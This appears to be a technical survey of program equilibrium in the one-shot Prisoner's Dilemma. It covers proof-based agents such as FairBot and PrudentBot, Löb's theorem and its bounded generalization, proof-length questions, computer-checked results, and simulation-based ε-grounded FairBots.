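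Two PrudentBots with main theories M₁ and M₂ and check theories K₁ and K₂ cooperate exactly when K₁ proves Con(M₂) and K₂ proves Con(M₁), provided that M₁ and M₂ are 1-consistent and have a shared core. A shared core is enough for two FairBots to cooperate, but PrudentBots also need these proofs of consistency.

Barasz and colleagues point out that the check theory can be a much higher PA+n, which lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe. With PA+2, for example, it cooperates with FairBot over PA+1. But no PA+n is high enough for FairBot over ZFC. For every n, ZFC proves that PA+n is consistent. If PA+n were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that too, and so would be inconsistent itself. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that Con(ZFC) implies Con(PA+n). If PA+n proved Con(ZFC), it would therefore prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness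 theorem rules out.

The designer of the PA program can solve the problem by adding the missing sentence, Con(ZFC), as an axiom. PrudentBot (PA; PA + Con(ZFC)) cooperates with the ZFC program. It also cooperates with copies of itself and with a FairBot over any PA+n, because Con(ZFC) implies that all those theories are consistent.

How a designer writes the axiom can also matter. Henk and Pakhomov's "slow" description of PA picks out the same axioms as the ordinary one, but PA cannot prove that if slow PA is consistent, then ordinary PA is too. A check theory built by adding the consistency of slow PA to PA therefore doesn't prove Con(PA) in its ordinary form, so a PrudentBot that uses this check theory defects against FairBot_PA. If its main theory is PA in the ordinary description, it also defects against its own copies.

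### How much a stronger check theory costs

It seems, then, that a designer can pick a very strong check theory. The worry is that a stronger theory is more likely to be wrong, but this is less of a problem for PrudentBot than it looks.

If ZFC were inconsistent, PA would prove that Con(ZFC) is false, so the check theory PA + Con(ZFC) would be inconsistent too. Every opponent would then pass the check, and PrudentBot would behave exactly like FairBot_PA. It would get 2 against CooperateBot instead of 3, but it would still be unexploitable because its main theory is PA. By contrast, a FairBot with ZFC as its *main* theory would cooperate with DefectBot and get 0.

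If the check theory K is consistent, a FairBot with an inconsistent theory T never passes the check. PA can prove that T is inconsistent by checking the contradiction, so a consistent K that contains PA cannot also prove Con(T). This holds even if K proves other falsehoods. So the main theory has to be 1-consistent to keep PrudentBot safe, but the check theory only has to be consistent. If K is inconsistent, PrudentBot loses one point against each CooperateBot.

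For any consistent K, PrudentBot (M; K) defects against a FairBot that uses K itself, because K doesn't prove Con(K). For example, PrudentBot (PA; PA + Con(ZFC)) cooperates with FairBot_ZFC but defects against FairBot over PA + Con(ZFC) or anything stronger. The designer of a PrudentBot therefore has to guess how strong other people's theories are, which the designer of a FairBot doesn't need to know. If the guess is too low, both players score one point less.

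Whether PrudentBot does better than FairBot therefore depends on who else is playing. In a population with c CooperateBots and r FairBots whose theories are sound but too strong for K, PrudentBot (M; K) gets one point more than FairBot_M from each CooperateBot and one point less from each of these FairBots. If there are no other relevant differences, its total is higher by c − r. A designer who expects many such FairBots and few CooperateBots may reasonably prefer FairBot.

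A designer can also help by choosing a weak main theory. Other PrudentBots have to prove that this theory is consistent, and Con(PA) is easier to prove than Con(ZFC). If everyone used PA as the main theory, PA+1 would be enough for every check. However, a program with a weak main theory fails to cooperate with some unusual partners. FairBot_PA defects against the simplest WaitFairBot, which cooperates only if PA is consistent. FairBot over PA+1 has that condition as an axiom, so it cooperates with WaitFairBot, by Löb's theorem. But its stronger theory also makes it harder for a PrudentBot to accept, and PrudentBot (PA; PA+1) defects against it.

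PrudentBot could avoid guessing the check theory if it could recognise FairBots and read each one's theory T from its code. It would then use PA + Con(T) as the check theory, and every FairBot it recognised would pass. A FairBot with an inconsistent T would pass too, but PrudentBot would again lose only a point. However, no program can reliably tell what another program does from its text, and a test that recognised only FairBots written in a familiar way would bring back CliqueBot's problem of rejecting programs that behave the same but are written differently.

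### A weak theory and a strong one

*Yet More Modal Combat* proposes a different way to defect against CooperateBot. The post objects to PrudentBot's question about DefectBot. A real opponent that found itself facing DefectBot might notice that something was wrong, and decide that investigating it mattered more than the game. A commenter replied that nothing like this happens in the formal model. The proposed program, in any case, considers only the opponent's behaviour towards itself. It uses a weak theory W and a strong theory S, as *Yet More Modal Combat* sets out:

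```
ExploitBot(opponent):
    if W proves that opponent cooperates when it reads ExploitBot:
        return D
    else if S proves that opponent cooperates when it reads ExploitBot:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

ExploitBot, named in a comment, defects against any program whose cooperation is easy to prove, such as CooperateBot, and cooperates if the proof requires the stronger theory. If S is sound, ExploitBot is unexploitable.

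The post suggests PA for W and PA+1 for S, which makes two copies of ExploitBot cooperate. Let E be the sentence "both copies cooperate". If PA proved E, the first search would succeed and both copies would defect. PA could verify this, so it would also prove the negation of E and be inconsistent. PA+1 has the axiom that PA is consistent, so it proves that PA does not prove E and that the first search therefore fails. Once that search fails, both programs act as FairBots over PA+1, and Löb's theorem in PA+1 gives a proof of E.

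A commenter pointed out that FairBot_PA and this ExploitBot defect against each other, because PA can't prove that ExploitBot's first search fails. More generally, according to another comment, ExploitBot and FairBot_T cooperate only if T proves that W is consistent. Otherwise T can't rule out that W proves everything, in which case ExploitBot would defect.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient when the searches are unlimited. If FairBot_T cooperated with ExploitBot, its run would be finished, and any W that contains Robinson arithmetic would prove how it ended. ExploitBot's first search would then succeed, and ExploitBot would defect. So a FairBot with a sound theory never cooperates with ExploitBot, even if its theory proves that W is consistent. For example, FairBot over PA+1 meets the commenter's condition when W is PA, but both programs still defect. According to the post,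 ExploitBot cooperates with some FairBots, but with unlimited searches that requires a W too weak to check a finished run. If W proves nothing, ExploitBot is a FairBot and cooperates with CooperateBot again.

The post also suggests using one theory for both searches, with a low limit on proof length in the first and a much higher limit in the second, and this removes the obstacle. A record of FairBot's run may be too long to fit into a short proof, so ExploitBot's first search can fail even though FairBot cooperates. FairBot can prove that the first search fails by checking every short candidate proof, which takes a long time but doesn't require any axiom about consistency.

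## Limited proof search, 2016 to 2026

A limit on proof length also lets a computer run FairBot, whereas most of the results so far depend on unlimited searches. Let FairBot(k), with proof budget k, be the version that checks every text of up to k symbols, returns C if one of them proves that the opponent cooperates, and otherwise returns D.

Limiting proof search makes cooperation harder to guarantee but safety easier, because a consistent theory is enough for safety when every program halts. In 2021 Barasz and colleagues added a note to their 2014 paper saying that bounded versions of its results had yet to be proved.

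A proof search with a small budget can fail to prove even the simplest facts. Critch and colleagues point out that no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten characters, though a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, should be plenty. FairBot(10) defects against CooperateBot because it can't prove in ten characters that CooperateBot cooperates.

### Why a fixed limit breaks Löb's theorem

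Here □_k X stands for the sentence "some proof of X in T has at most k symbols", where T is a fixed theory. Löb's theorem fails if □_k replaces ordinary provability. Every consistent T with enough arithmetic proves □_k X → X for some X that it does not prove. The contradiction ⊥ is one such X. Only finitely many texts have at most k symbols, and T can prove case by case that none of them is a proof of ⊥. So T proves □_k ⊥ → ⊥, but it does not prove ⊥.

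For any fixed k, T proves □_k X → X for every sentence X. If X has a proof of at most k symbols, T proves X, and otherwise T can verify that no such proof exists. Löb's assumption is strong when the search is unlimited, but with a fixed limit it holds for every sentence, true or false, so it doesn't imply that a given sentence is provable.

When proof length is limited, the steps of Löb's proof also count toward the limit. If X and "if X then Y" each have a proof of k symbols, the combined proof of Y has about 2k symbols. Proving that a text is a valid proof usually takes more symbols than the text itself. Two FairBots might therefore prove everything they need about each other's code but reach the limit just before proving that the other cooperates.

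Critch avoids this by proving one statement about all budgets at once. A proof that something holds for every k has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the length of k itself, which is about lg k binary digits, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. For large k, this leaves nearly all of the budget free. The contradiction ⊥ is also no longer a counterexample, because "for every k, □_k ⊥ → ⊥" means that no proof of any length ends in a contradiction, which is Con(T), and T does not prove Con(T).

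### Critch's bounded theorem

Critch proved the theorem in 2016 and published it in a journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019). The theorem concerns a single proof system, S. The proof expansion function, e, bounds the length of the proofs S needs to check other proofs. If X has a proof of at most k symbols, then S can prove □_k X in at most e(k) symbols, and S can also prove this fact about itself.

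Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, and let f be an increasing computable function such that f(k) eventually exceeds e(C lg k), whatever the constant C. To save space, p and f below stand for p[k] and f(k). The theorem reads:

*If S proves □_f p → p for all k above some k₁, then S proves p for all k above some k₂.*

For FairBot, p is the statement that FairBot(k) cooperates with a copy of itself, and f(k) = k. S proves □_k p → p from FairBot's code.

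The proof follows the one for Löb's theorem but also counts symbols. It uses a function g(k), written g, that grows faster than every multiple of lg k, but slowly enough that e(g) stays well below f. If f(k) = k and e is a polynomial, g(k) = (lg k)² works. C is a constant that may change from line to line.

1. S ⊢ ψ ↔ (□_g ψ → p). The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ψ for each k.
2. S ⊢ □_a(ψ → (□_g ψ → p)), where a = C lg k. The proof of line 1 has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds about lg k symbols.
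3. S ⊢ □_g ψ → □_b(□_g ψ → p), where b = g + C lg k. Joining two proofs adds their lengths.
4. S ⊢ □_g ψ → □_c □_g ψ, where c = e(g). This is the cost of checking a proof of g symbols.
5. S ⊢ □_g ψ → □_h p, where h = g + e(g) + C lg k. Join the proofs in lines 3 and 4.
6. S ⊢ □_g ψ → p, for large k. By then h is below f, so the theorem's assumption applies.
7. S ⊢ ψ, for large k. Line 6 is the right-hand side of line 1.
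8. S ⊢ □_g ψ, for large k. The proof of line 7 has a fixed length, so applying it to a particular k eventually takes fewer than g symbols.
9. S ⊢ p, for large k. Combine lines 6 and 8.

The proof of line 9 also has a fixed length, say M. For a particular k, FairBot(k) therefore needs a proof of about M + C lg k symbols, which fits into its budget once k is large enough.

### Different programs with different budgets

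Critch's second theorem covers two programs with separate code and separate limits on proof length. It uses an increasing function G to raise each program's limit when the opponent's source code is longer. A program A with parameter m is G-fair if S proves that A cooperates whenever a proof of at most m + G(ℓ) symbols shows that the opponent cooperates with A, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. The theorem states that for any two G-fair programs A and B, there is a number r such that A with parameter m and B with parameter n cooperate with each other whenever m and n both exceed r. It requires that e not grow too fast and that G grow fast enough.

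To see why, let p[k] be the statement that A and B cooperate for all m and n greater than k, and suppose that p[k] has a proof of at most k/2 symbols. Applying p[k] to a particular m and n adds roughly C(lg m + lg n) symbols. In program A's budget, half of m covers the k/2 symbols, because m is greater than k. The other half covers C lg m once m is large. The extra budget G covers C lg n, because B's code contains the number n. So A finds its proof and cooperates, and B does the same. This reasoning can be carried out in S, so S proves that if p[k] has a proof of at most k/2 symbols, then p[k] holds. The bounded theorem then gives p[k] for all large k.

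Without G, a FairBot with a million-symbol budget could not write down the name of an opponent whose budget is a number with two million digits.

A FairBot with limited proof search may defect against a program that cooperates if the proof of that cooperation is too long. Critch and colleagues mention opponents made of "spaghetti code", which a FairBot defects against because it cannot analyse them within its budget. With unlimited search, FairBot would cooperate with any such program that halts and returns C.

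### How large the budgets have to be

The theorem shows that r exists but does not compute it. The value of r also depends on both programs, so a designer who has to choose m before seeing the opponent cannot tell whether m is large enough. If it isn't, FairBot may defect and both players get 1 instead of 2.

Critch and colleagues assumed that e is linear. Duclaux and colleagues proved a polynomial bound of degree 16 for a specific system. With g(k) = (lg k)², that bound makes e(g) about (lg k)³², which stays below k only once k exceeds 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, even ignoring all constants. The general argument needs k to be this large with that choice of g, but the shortest actual proof could be far shorter.

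Running time is a separate problem. With an alphabet of 64 characters, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ texts of length 100, so searching them in alphabetical order is infeasible. But the theorem does not depend on the search order. Critch and colleagues note that if both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a tiny fraction of a second. The researchers conjecture that two FairBots with a good search method could cooperate on an ordinary retail computer, but leave open how much the two implementations could differ and still cooperate this way.

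### An extension to two proof systems

Critch's theorems assume that both programs search for proofs in S. The extension here, which is not in his paper, follows from the bounded theorem much as the shared core argument follows from Löb's theorem.

Let FairBot₁(k) search for proofs in T₁ and FairBot₂(k) in T₂, with S as the shared core theory. Suppose a known procedure turns every S-proof of n symbols into proofs of the same sentence in T₁ and T₂, each with at most t(n) symbols. If T₁ or T₂ uses a different language from S, the procedure also translates the sentence. S must prove that the procedure works and that the bound t holds. Let p[k] be the statement that FairBot₁(k) and FairBot₂(k) cooperate with each other.

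If S has a proof of p[k] with at most f(k) symbols, it also has a proof of each program's move with about C lg k more symbols. The procedure turns these into proofs in T₁ and T₂ of at most t(f(k) + C lg k) symbols. If that bound is no more than k, both programs find their proofs and cooperate. This argument can be carried out in S, so S proves that if p[k] has a proof in S of at most f(k) symbols, then p[k] is true.

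The bounded theorem also requires f(k) to eventually exceed e(C lg k) for every constant C. Both requirements can hold only if, for every C, t(e(C lg k)) stays below k for large k. With n = lg k, this condition becomes t(e(Cn)) < 2ⁿ. So t(e(n)), which accounts for checking a proof and then translating the result, must grow more slowly than any exponential function.

| Translation cost t(n) | If e is linear | If e(n) = n¹⁶ |
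|---|---|---|
| 10n | Argument works | Argument works |
| n³ | Argument works | Argument works |
| 2 to the power √n | Argument works | Argument fails |
| 2ⁿ | Argument fails | Argument fails |

Translating a PA proof into ZFC line by line lengthens it at most polynomially, so FairBot_PA(k) and FairBot_ZFC(k) cooperate for all large k.

Proof length can matter even when two programs use the same axioms. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, notes that the usual proof systems translate into each other with polynomial growth. But a system that cannot refer back to an earlier line has to prove it again each time, so converting a proof into that form may lengthen it exponentially. Removing the cut rule, which lets a proof use lemmas, can lengthen proofs by more than any fixed tower of exponentials. So if one FairBot accepts only proofs without cuts, the argument gives no guarantee,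 even though the two programs could prove the same theorems. This difference would not matter if search were unlimited.

A designer can allow for a translation that makes proofs much longer by choosing a large budget that can be written compactly. If the budget is 2ᵏ, the program's code only has to contain k, so the statements about it stay short. The requirement becomes t(e(C lg k)) < 2ᵏ, which even t(n) = 2ⁿ satisfies when e is a polynomial. The extension thus depends on the size of the budget relative to the length of the text needed to write it.

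### Computer-checked results

In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues published a computer-checked theory of bounded FairBots in about 159,000 lines of Lean. Their system is PA with two extra constants, one for cooperation and one for defection, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. They measure proof length in symbols. About 96,000 of the lines prove the degree-16 bound on the resources needed for checking, which earlier work had assumed in a stronger form. Using the degree-16 bound, they proved that two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate for all large k.

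*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, describes a Lean library of nine programs with limited proof search. People wrote proofs for all 45 pairings, and an automated system then re-proved 40 of them without help. Berns's Lean library *ModalAgents*, also from 2026, formalizes the 2014 paper's modal agents, which have unlimited proof search, so it contains no proof lengths.

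Formalization also revealed a mistake in Critch and colleagues' answer to their own exercise about DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if DIMCID cooperates, then the opponent defects". They answered that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large budgets it defects against everyone. A proof that DIMCID defects makes the "if" part false, which proves the whole sentence and so makes DIMCID defect. Its defection is therefore self-fulfilling in the way the bounded theorem requires.

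### FairBot against CupodBot

CupodBot(k) cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects. Critch and colleagues conjectured that when FairBot(k) and CupodBot(k) play each other, FairBot(k) defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates. Exchanging C and D appears to turn each program into the other, which suggests that they make opposite moves. This symmetry does not prove it, because ordinary arithmetic has to represent C and D as particular numbers, such as 0 and 1, and exchanging 0 and 1 in a proof does not generally leave a valid proof.

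The two constants solve this problem. PA's own axioms do not contain them, and the added axiom treats them alike, so exchanging them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. This exchange alone would not change the programs' code numbers, which also appear in the sentences, so Duclaux and colleagues write each program's name as an expression containing the constants. Exchanging them then turns FairBot's name into CupodBot's.

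FairBot(k) searches for a proof that CupodBot(k) cooperates, and CupodBot(k) searches for a proof that FairBot(k) defects. Swapping the constants turns each sentence into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which is impossible because FairBot is unexploitable. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. This holds for every k, not only large ones.

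The argument requires both programs to use the same system and budget, so it wouldn't apply to a FairBot using ZFC and a CupodBot using PA.

### Consistency within a budget

Duclaux and colleagues also studied all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program paired with itself, and settled 69. The remaining nine depend on how long it takes to prove that a search fails.

A proof of this kind does not always fit within the search's length limit. Suppose a program searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding a proof would make the program cooperate, and the proof's conclusion would be false. So if the system is sound, the search fails and the program defects. "This program defects" is then true but has no proof of at most k symbols.

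One unsettled case is FairBot(k) against CupodTrollBot(k), which searches for a proof that its opponent is literally CupodBot, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. FairBot is not CupodBot, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. But to cooperate, FairBot must prove in at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search fails. That search would succeed if the theory S had a short enough proof of a contradiction, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. So a few more lines would extend a proof that the search fails into a proof that S has no proof of a contradiction up to about k symbols long.

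Let Con_S(n) be the statement that no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. FairBot can cooperate with CupodTrollBot only if S proves Con_S(n) in about n symbols. If CupodTrollBot compared the two texts directly, as CliqueBot does, its run would be a short calculation, and FairBot would cooperate for large k.

S can always prove Con_S(n) by checking every text of up to n symbols, but that proof is exponentially long. Pudlák describes a much shorter one. A proof of n symbols can only contain formulas of limited complexity, and a theory can define truth for those formulas even though it cannot define truth for all formulas. The theory can then prove that every line of such a proof is true, so the last line cannot be a contradiction. This gives a proof of polynomial length for many theories, including PA and Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory.

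Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that a proof of Con_S(n) needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0 that depends on the theory. His argument uses the sentence "This sentence has no proof of at most n symbols". The sentence is true, so any proof of it must have more than n symbols. But it follows from Con_S(n) with little extra work, which rules out a very short proof of Con_S(n).

For some proof systems, Pudlák reports tighter bounds on the length of the shortest proof, with an upper bound of a constant times n and a lower bound of a constant times n/(lg n)². These bounds would still not settle the nine cases, because they allow the shortest proof to have either n/2 or 2n symbols. A different way of counting symbols could therefore change which programs cooperate.

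Friedman's bound also implies that, for large n, both programs cooperate when CupodBot has budget n and FairBot has an exponentially larger budget m. CupodBot defects only if it finds a proof of at most n symbols that FairBot defects. FairBot would cooperate if S had a contradiction of up to about m symbols, so a proof that FairBot defects would also give a short proof that S has no contradiction of up to about that length. Friedman's bound rules this out for large n, so CupodBot cooperates. FairBot can prove that CupodBot cooperates by checking every text that CupodBot checked, so it cooperates too. FairBot's larger budget therefore lowers its own payoff from 3 to 2 and raises CupodBot's from 0 to 2.

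### PrudentBot with a budget

PrudentBot, which also checks that its opponent defects against DefectBot, has the same problem. When search is limited, PA can prove without PA+1 that FairBot(k) passes this check, but the proof amounts to showing that no PA proof of length up to about k reaches a contradiction.

Critch and colleagues asked whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues define one that conducts both searches in S with budget k, and show that it gets 3 against CooperateBot. They could not determine whether it reaches mutual cooperation or mutual defection with FairBot or with its own copies. They write that a program with budgets can move only to a larger budget, not to a stronger system. That is true in their framework, which has one system, but a program could still use PA for its main search and PA+1 for the check.

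Pudlák's results suggest that either change would work. If a theory proves Con(S), it proves Con_S(n) in about lg n symbols, by applying the general statement to n. A PrudentBot that checks with PA+1 can therefore accept a FairBot_PA whose budget is equal to its own or much larger. PA can verify this for all budgets, so the bounded theorem applies and the two programs cooperate when their budgets are large. A PrudentBot that checks with PA needs a check budget polynomial in the opponent's budget. The opponent also has to prove that it will pass the check, which it can do if PA can verify Pudlák's construction for every n.

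When proof search has a budget, the check theory K only has to prove Con_T(n), rather than Con(T), for an opponent that uses T. Con_T(n) is the statement that no T-proof of length at most n derives a contradiction, and n here is roughly the opponent's budget. If T is consistent, every K with enough arithmetic can prove Con_T(n), so the important question is how long the proof is.

| Check theory K | Opponent's theory T | Length of K's proof of Con_T(n) |
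|---|---|---|
| PA+1 | PA | About lg n |
| PA | PA | At most polynomial in n |
| PA | PA+1 | At most exponential; Pudlák conjectures that no polynomial is enough |
| PA+1 | ZFC | At most exponential; Pudlák conjectures that no polynomial is enough |

Pudlák conjectured that if T proves Con(K), then K has no polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n). If he is right, a PrudentBot that checks with PA+1 would need a budget larger than any polynomial in n to accept FairBot_ZFC. Even with such a budget, the two might not cooperate, because FairBot_ZFC would also have to prove, within its own budget, that it passes PrudentBot's check.

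Proving the conjecture would be extremely hard, since it would imply that P ≠ NP. In *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, Monroe (2026) describes even a weaker version as open, namely that every sound theory of a broad kind has some true extension whose bounded consistency it cannot prove in polynomial length.

PA can nevertheless check some stronger theories with short proofs. Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, studied PA with the added axiom that "slow" PA is consistent. Monroe reports that PA proves the bounded consistency of this stronger theory in polynomial length. PA does not prove the theory's full consistency, so a PrudentBot that checks with PA would reject a FairBot using this theory if both had unlimited search. With a large enough polynomial budget for the check, the FairBot passes.

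## Proof against simulation, 2019 to 2022

A program can also predict its opponent's move by running the opponent, which requires no axioms or proof search. The simplest version runs the opponent and copies its move. This works against CooperateBot and DefectBot, but two copies playing each other never finish. Howard avoided this problem by comparing the programs' texts.

Two programs that simulate each other can loop forever. Oesterheld (2018) solved this problem in *Robust program equilibrium* by adding a random choice. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates without simulating the opponent with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move.

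```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        run opponent on GroundedFairBot's source code
        return the same move
```

Oesterheld likens it to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's previous move. Here the game has only one round, and a simulation takes the place of the previous round.

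### Why the simulation ends

If two copies play each other with ε = 0.1, Player 1's program stops at once with probability 0.1 and otherwise runs Player 2's program, which does the same with Player 1's program, and so on. Each run leads to another with probability 0.9, so the expected number of nested runs after the first is 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε = 9. The chance of 100 or more nested runs is about 1 in 38,000, and the chance that they never end is zero.

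The innermost run returns C, and every run around it copies that move, so both programs always cooperate. The players can choose different values of ε, and one of them can choose 0 as long as the other doesn't.

The random choice makes the program slightly exploitable. Against DefectBot with ε = 0.1, it cooperates a tenth of the time, so it scores 0.9 points on average and DefectBot scores 1.2. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the simulation. With ε = 0.01, the loss is only 0.01 points, but two copies need 100 runs on average. An opponent that always defects scores 1 + 2ε on average, and one that cooperates scores 2, so two copies form a program equilibrium if ε is at most 1/2. With Oesterheld's payoffs, which reward cooperation more, the limit is 2/3.

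In return, the ε-grounded FairBot has no theory that could prove falsehoods. SearchBot gets a payoff of 3 from a FairBot that uses PA + ¬Con(PA), but it does no better than DefectBot against the ε-grounded FairBot. No opponent can reduce the ε-grounded FairBot's expected payoff below 1 − ε.

### Where Löb's theorem enters

In his 2022 note, Oesterheld showed that the ε-grounded FairBot, which simulates its opponent, and FairBot, which searches for proofs, cooperate with each other. FairBot has to prove something about a program that makes random choices, so Oesterheld gives that program a string of random bits as an extra input. If ε = 1/8, for example, the program returns C when the first three bits are all 0 and runs the opponent for the other seven combinations. Once the bits are fixed, the program is deterministic, and a proof in PA can go through the cases.

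Let F be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot", and let G be the sentence "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot, whatever the random bits are".

1. PA ⊢ □G → F. This follows from FairBot's code.
2. PA ⊢ F → G. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move.
3. PA ⊢ □G → G. Combine lines 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ G. Apply Löb's theorem.

FairBot therefore finds a proof of G and cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot does too.

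The second line is F → G because a simulator responds to the move itself. Between two FairBots it would be □F → G, because the second program would also need a proof. FairBot is in effect playing a copy of itself, which is how Oesterheld explains the result. The four lines don't depend on the value of ε. A program that always copied its opponent would also cooperate with FairBot, because FairBot doesn't simulate anything and so no endless chain of simulations can start.

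All the proofs in the note use PA, but this one works for FairBot_T whenever T contains a core theory that obeys Löb's theorem and can prove lines 1 and 2. The proof involves only one theory. The simulator must be able to run FairBot_T, but it doesn't need T's axioms or a translation of T's sentences. If the two programs use different languages, the simulator needs an interpreter for FairBot's language, and T needs an accurate description of the simulator's language.

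Playing against a simulator does not fix a badly designed proof search. The version of FairBot that stops at the first proof or disproof is not guaranteed to cooperate with a copy of itself. It is not guaranteed to cooperate with a simulator either, because the simulator only returns FairBot's own move.

### Proving a conditional instead

CIMCIC, from Critch and colleagues, looks only for a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates if CIMCIC does. Its name stands for "Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation from the opponent".

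CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem to cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot. FairBot's code ensures that it cooperates if CIMCIC does, which is the conditional CIMCIC tries to prove. Any theory T that can prove this fact about the code can replace PA, even if Löb's theorem fails for T.

Two identical copies of CIMCIC cooperate for an even simpler reason. Oesterheld points out in an interview (Filan, 2026, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*) that the two halves of the conditional are then the same statement, and any logic proves "if X, then X".

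If the two programs differ, even by a space, the halves are no longer identical. A short argument still avoids Löb's theorem, and it works even if the programs use different theories. Let CIMCIC₁ search for proofs in T₁ and CIMCIC₂ in T₂, where both theories contain PA. Let A be the sentence "CIMCIC₁ cooperates with CIMCIC₂" and B the sentence "CIMCIC₂ cooperates with CIMCIC₁".

1. PA ⊢ A → □₂A. If CIMCIC₁ cooperates, its run has finished, and T₂ can check it.
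2. PA ⊢ □₂A → □₂(B → A). A proof of A extends to a proof of "if B, then A".
3. PA ⊢ □₂(B → A) → B. This follows from the code of CIMCIC₂.
4. PA ⊢ A → B. Combine lines 1, 2 and 3.

T₁ contains PA, so it also proves A → B, and CIMCIC₁ cooperates. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, CIMCIC₂ cooperates. If one program uses ZFC, the proof needs only the usual translation of arithmetic into set theory.

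The argument is shorter if FairBot replaces CIMCIC₂, because □₂A implies B directly by FairBot's code. CIMCIC₁ again proves A → B and cooperates. A is then provable in T₂ by verifying CIMCIC₁'s finished run, which gives FairBot the proof it needs.

Critch and colleagues did use a version of Löb's theorem for these pairings, because their programs have proof budgets. With a budget, line 1 can fail because the proof that CIMCIC₁ cooperates may be longer than the proof that CIMCIC₁ found, and may therefore exceed the opponent's budget.

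### The compatibility theorem

PrudentBot needs a small change before it can cooperate with a simulator. It checks that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded FairBot fails this check because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore added a threshold θ, so that PrudentBot_θ only has to prove in PA+1 that its opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ.

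With ε = 1/8, the ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot for seven of the eight possible settings of the first three bits, a probability of 0.875. It therefore passes the check if θ = 0.75. PrudentBot then follows the same rule as FairBot, so the four-line proof applies and both programs get 2.

If θ = 0.95, the ε-grounded FairBot fails the check and PrudentBot defects. The simulator still cooperates an eighth of the time, so PrudentBot expects 1.25 points and the simulator 0.875. Both do worse than if they had cooperated, because PrudentBot's designer set θ slightly too high for the simulator to pass. When θ is exactly 0.875, the programs cooperate. As worded, one of Oesterheld's propositions implies that PrudentBot defects in this case, but his proof and his main theorem imply that it cooperates.

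The theorem covers FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot_θ and the ε-grounded FairBot. If θ is at most 1 − ε, any two of these programs cooperate, including two copies of the same one. If ε is also within the limit set by the payoffs, each pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot defects against all four, and they defect against it, except that the ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates at random.

Two designers can therefore choose entirely different methods without consulting each other, and their programs can still cooperate. But the theorem doesn't cover differences in axioms, because every program in it uses PA. The next table lists what each pairing needs when the theories vary. As before, PrudentBot (M; K) has main theory M and check theory K.

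| Pairing | What the theories need |
|---|---|
| Two ε-grounded FairBots | No theory involved |
| ε-grounded FairBot and CIMCIC_T | T proves that the simulator cooperates if CIMCIC does |
| ε-grounded FairBot and FairBot_T | T contains a core that obeys Löb's theorem |
| ε-grounded FairBot and PrudentBot_θ (M; K) | The same for M; K can check finished runs; θ ≤ 1 − ε |
| CIMCIC and either CIMCIC or FairBot | Both theories contain PA |
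| PrudentBot_θ (M; K) and either FairBot_T or CIMCIC_T | M and T share a core; K proves Con(T) |

PrudentBot cooperates with the simulator more easily than with most FairBots. When ε = 1/8, K only has to verify eight short runs to check how the simulator plays against DefectBot, and Oesterheld notes that PA is enough for this. So a PrudentBot that uses PA for both searches cooperates with the simulator, even though it defects against FairBot_PA and its own copies.

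Suppose instead that FairBot and CIMCIC switch to ZFC, while PrudentBot stays with PA and PA+1. FairBot and CIMCIC still cooperate with each other and with the simulator. PrudentBot now defects against FairBot and CIMCIC, because its check theory, PA+1, doesn't prove Con(ZFC).

### Which method is cheaper

Oesterheld argued in his original paper that simulation takes less computation than proof, and ten short runs do take far less than searching through every text in alphabetical order. Critch and colleagues replied that a proof search could be faster than mutual simulation if it started with the statements most likely to resolve the circular reasoning. They concede a trade-off between speed and how freely the two implementations can vary.

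Filan made a similar objection to Oesterheld in the interview. The proof of Löb's theorem takes a fixed amount of computation, whereas two programs that simulate each other go through about 1/ε rounds that yield no new information. Oesterheld agreed that this is wasteful when ε is very small. He suggested running the opponent through a compiler that recognises the pattern. The compiler could draw the number of nested runs at random without carrying them out, or detect that the answer will be C in any case. Filan said that such a compiler is already checking for proofs, and Oesterheld agreed that it would check for some specific kinds.

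Simulation and proof search are closer than the dispute suggests. Duclaux and colleagues describe a successful simulation as a concrete proof of what the simulated program does. If the opponent is deterministic, the record of the run is the kind of proof that PA can always check. A proof search can look for a much shorter proof, but the search may take far longer than the simulation.

Simulation has a clearer advantage against opponents that are hard to analyse. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network. It may be impossible to prove anything useful about the network's output, but a simulator can still run it. Simulation saves little computation against a FairBot, though. Unless the simulator randomly chooses to cooperate at once, it has to run FairBot's whole proof search, however inefficient that search is.

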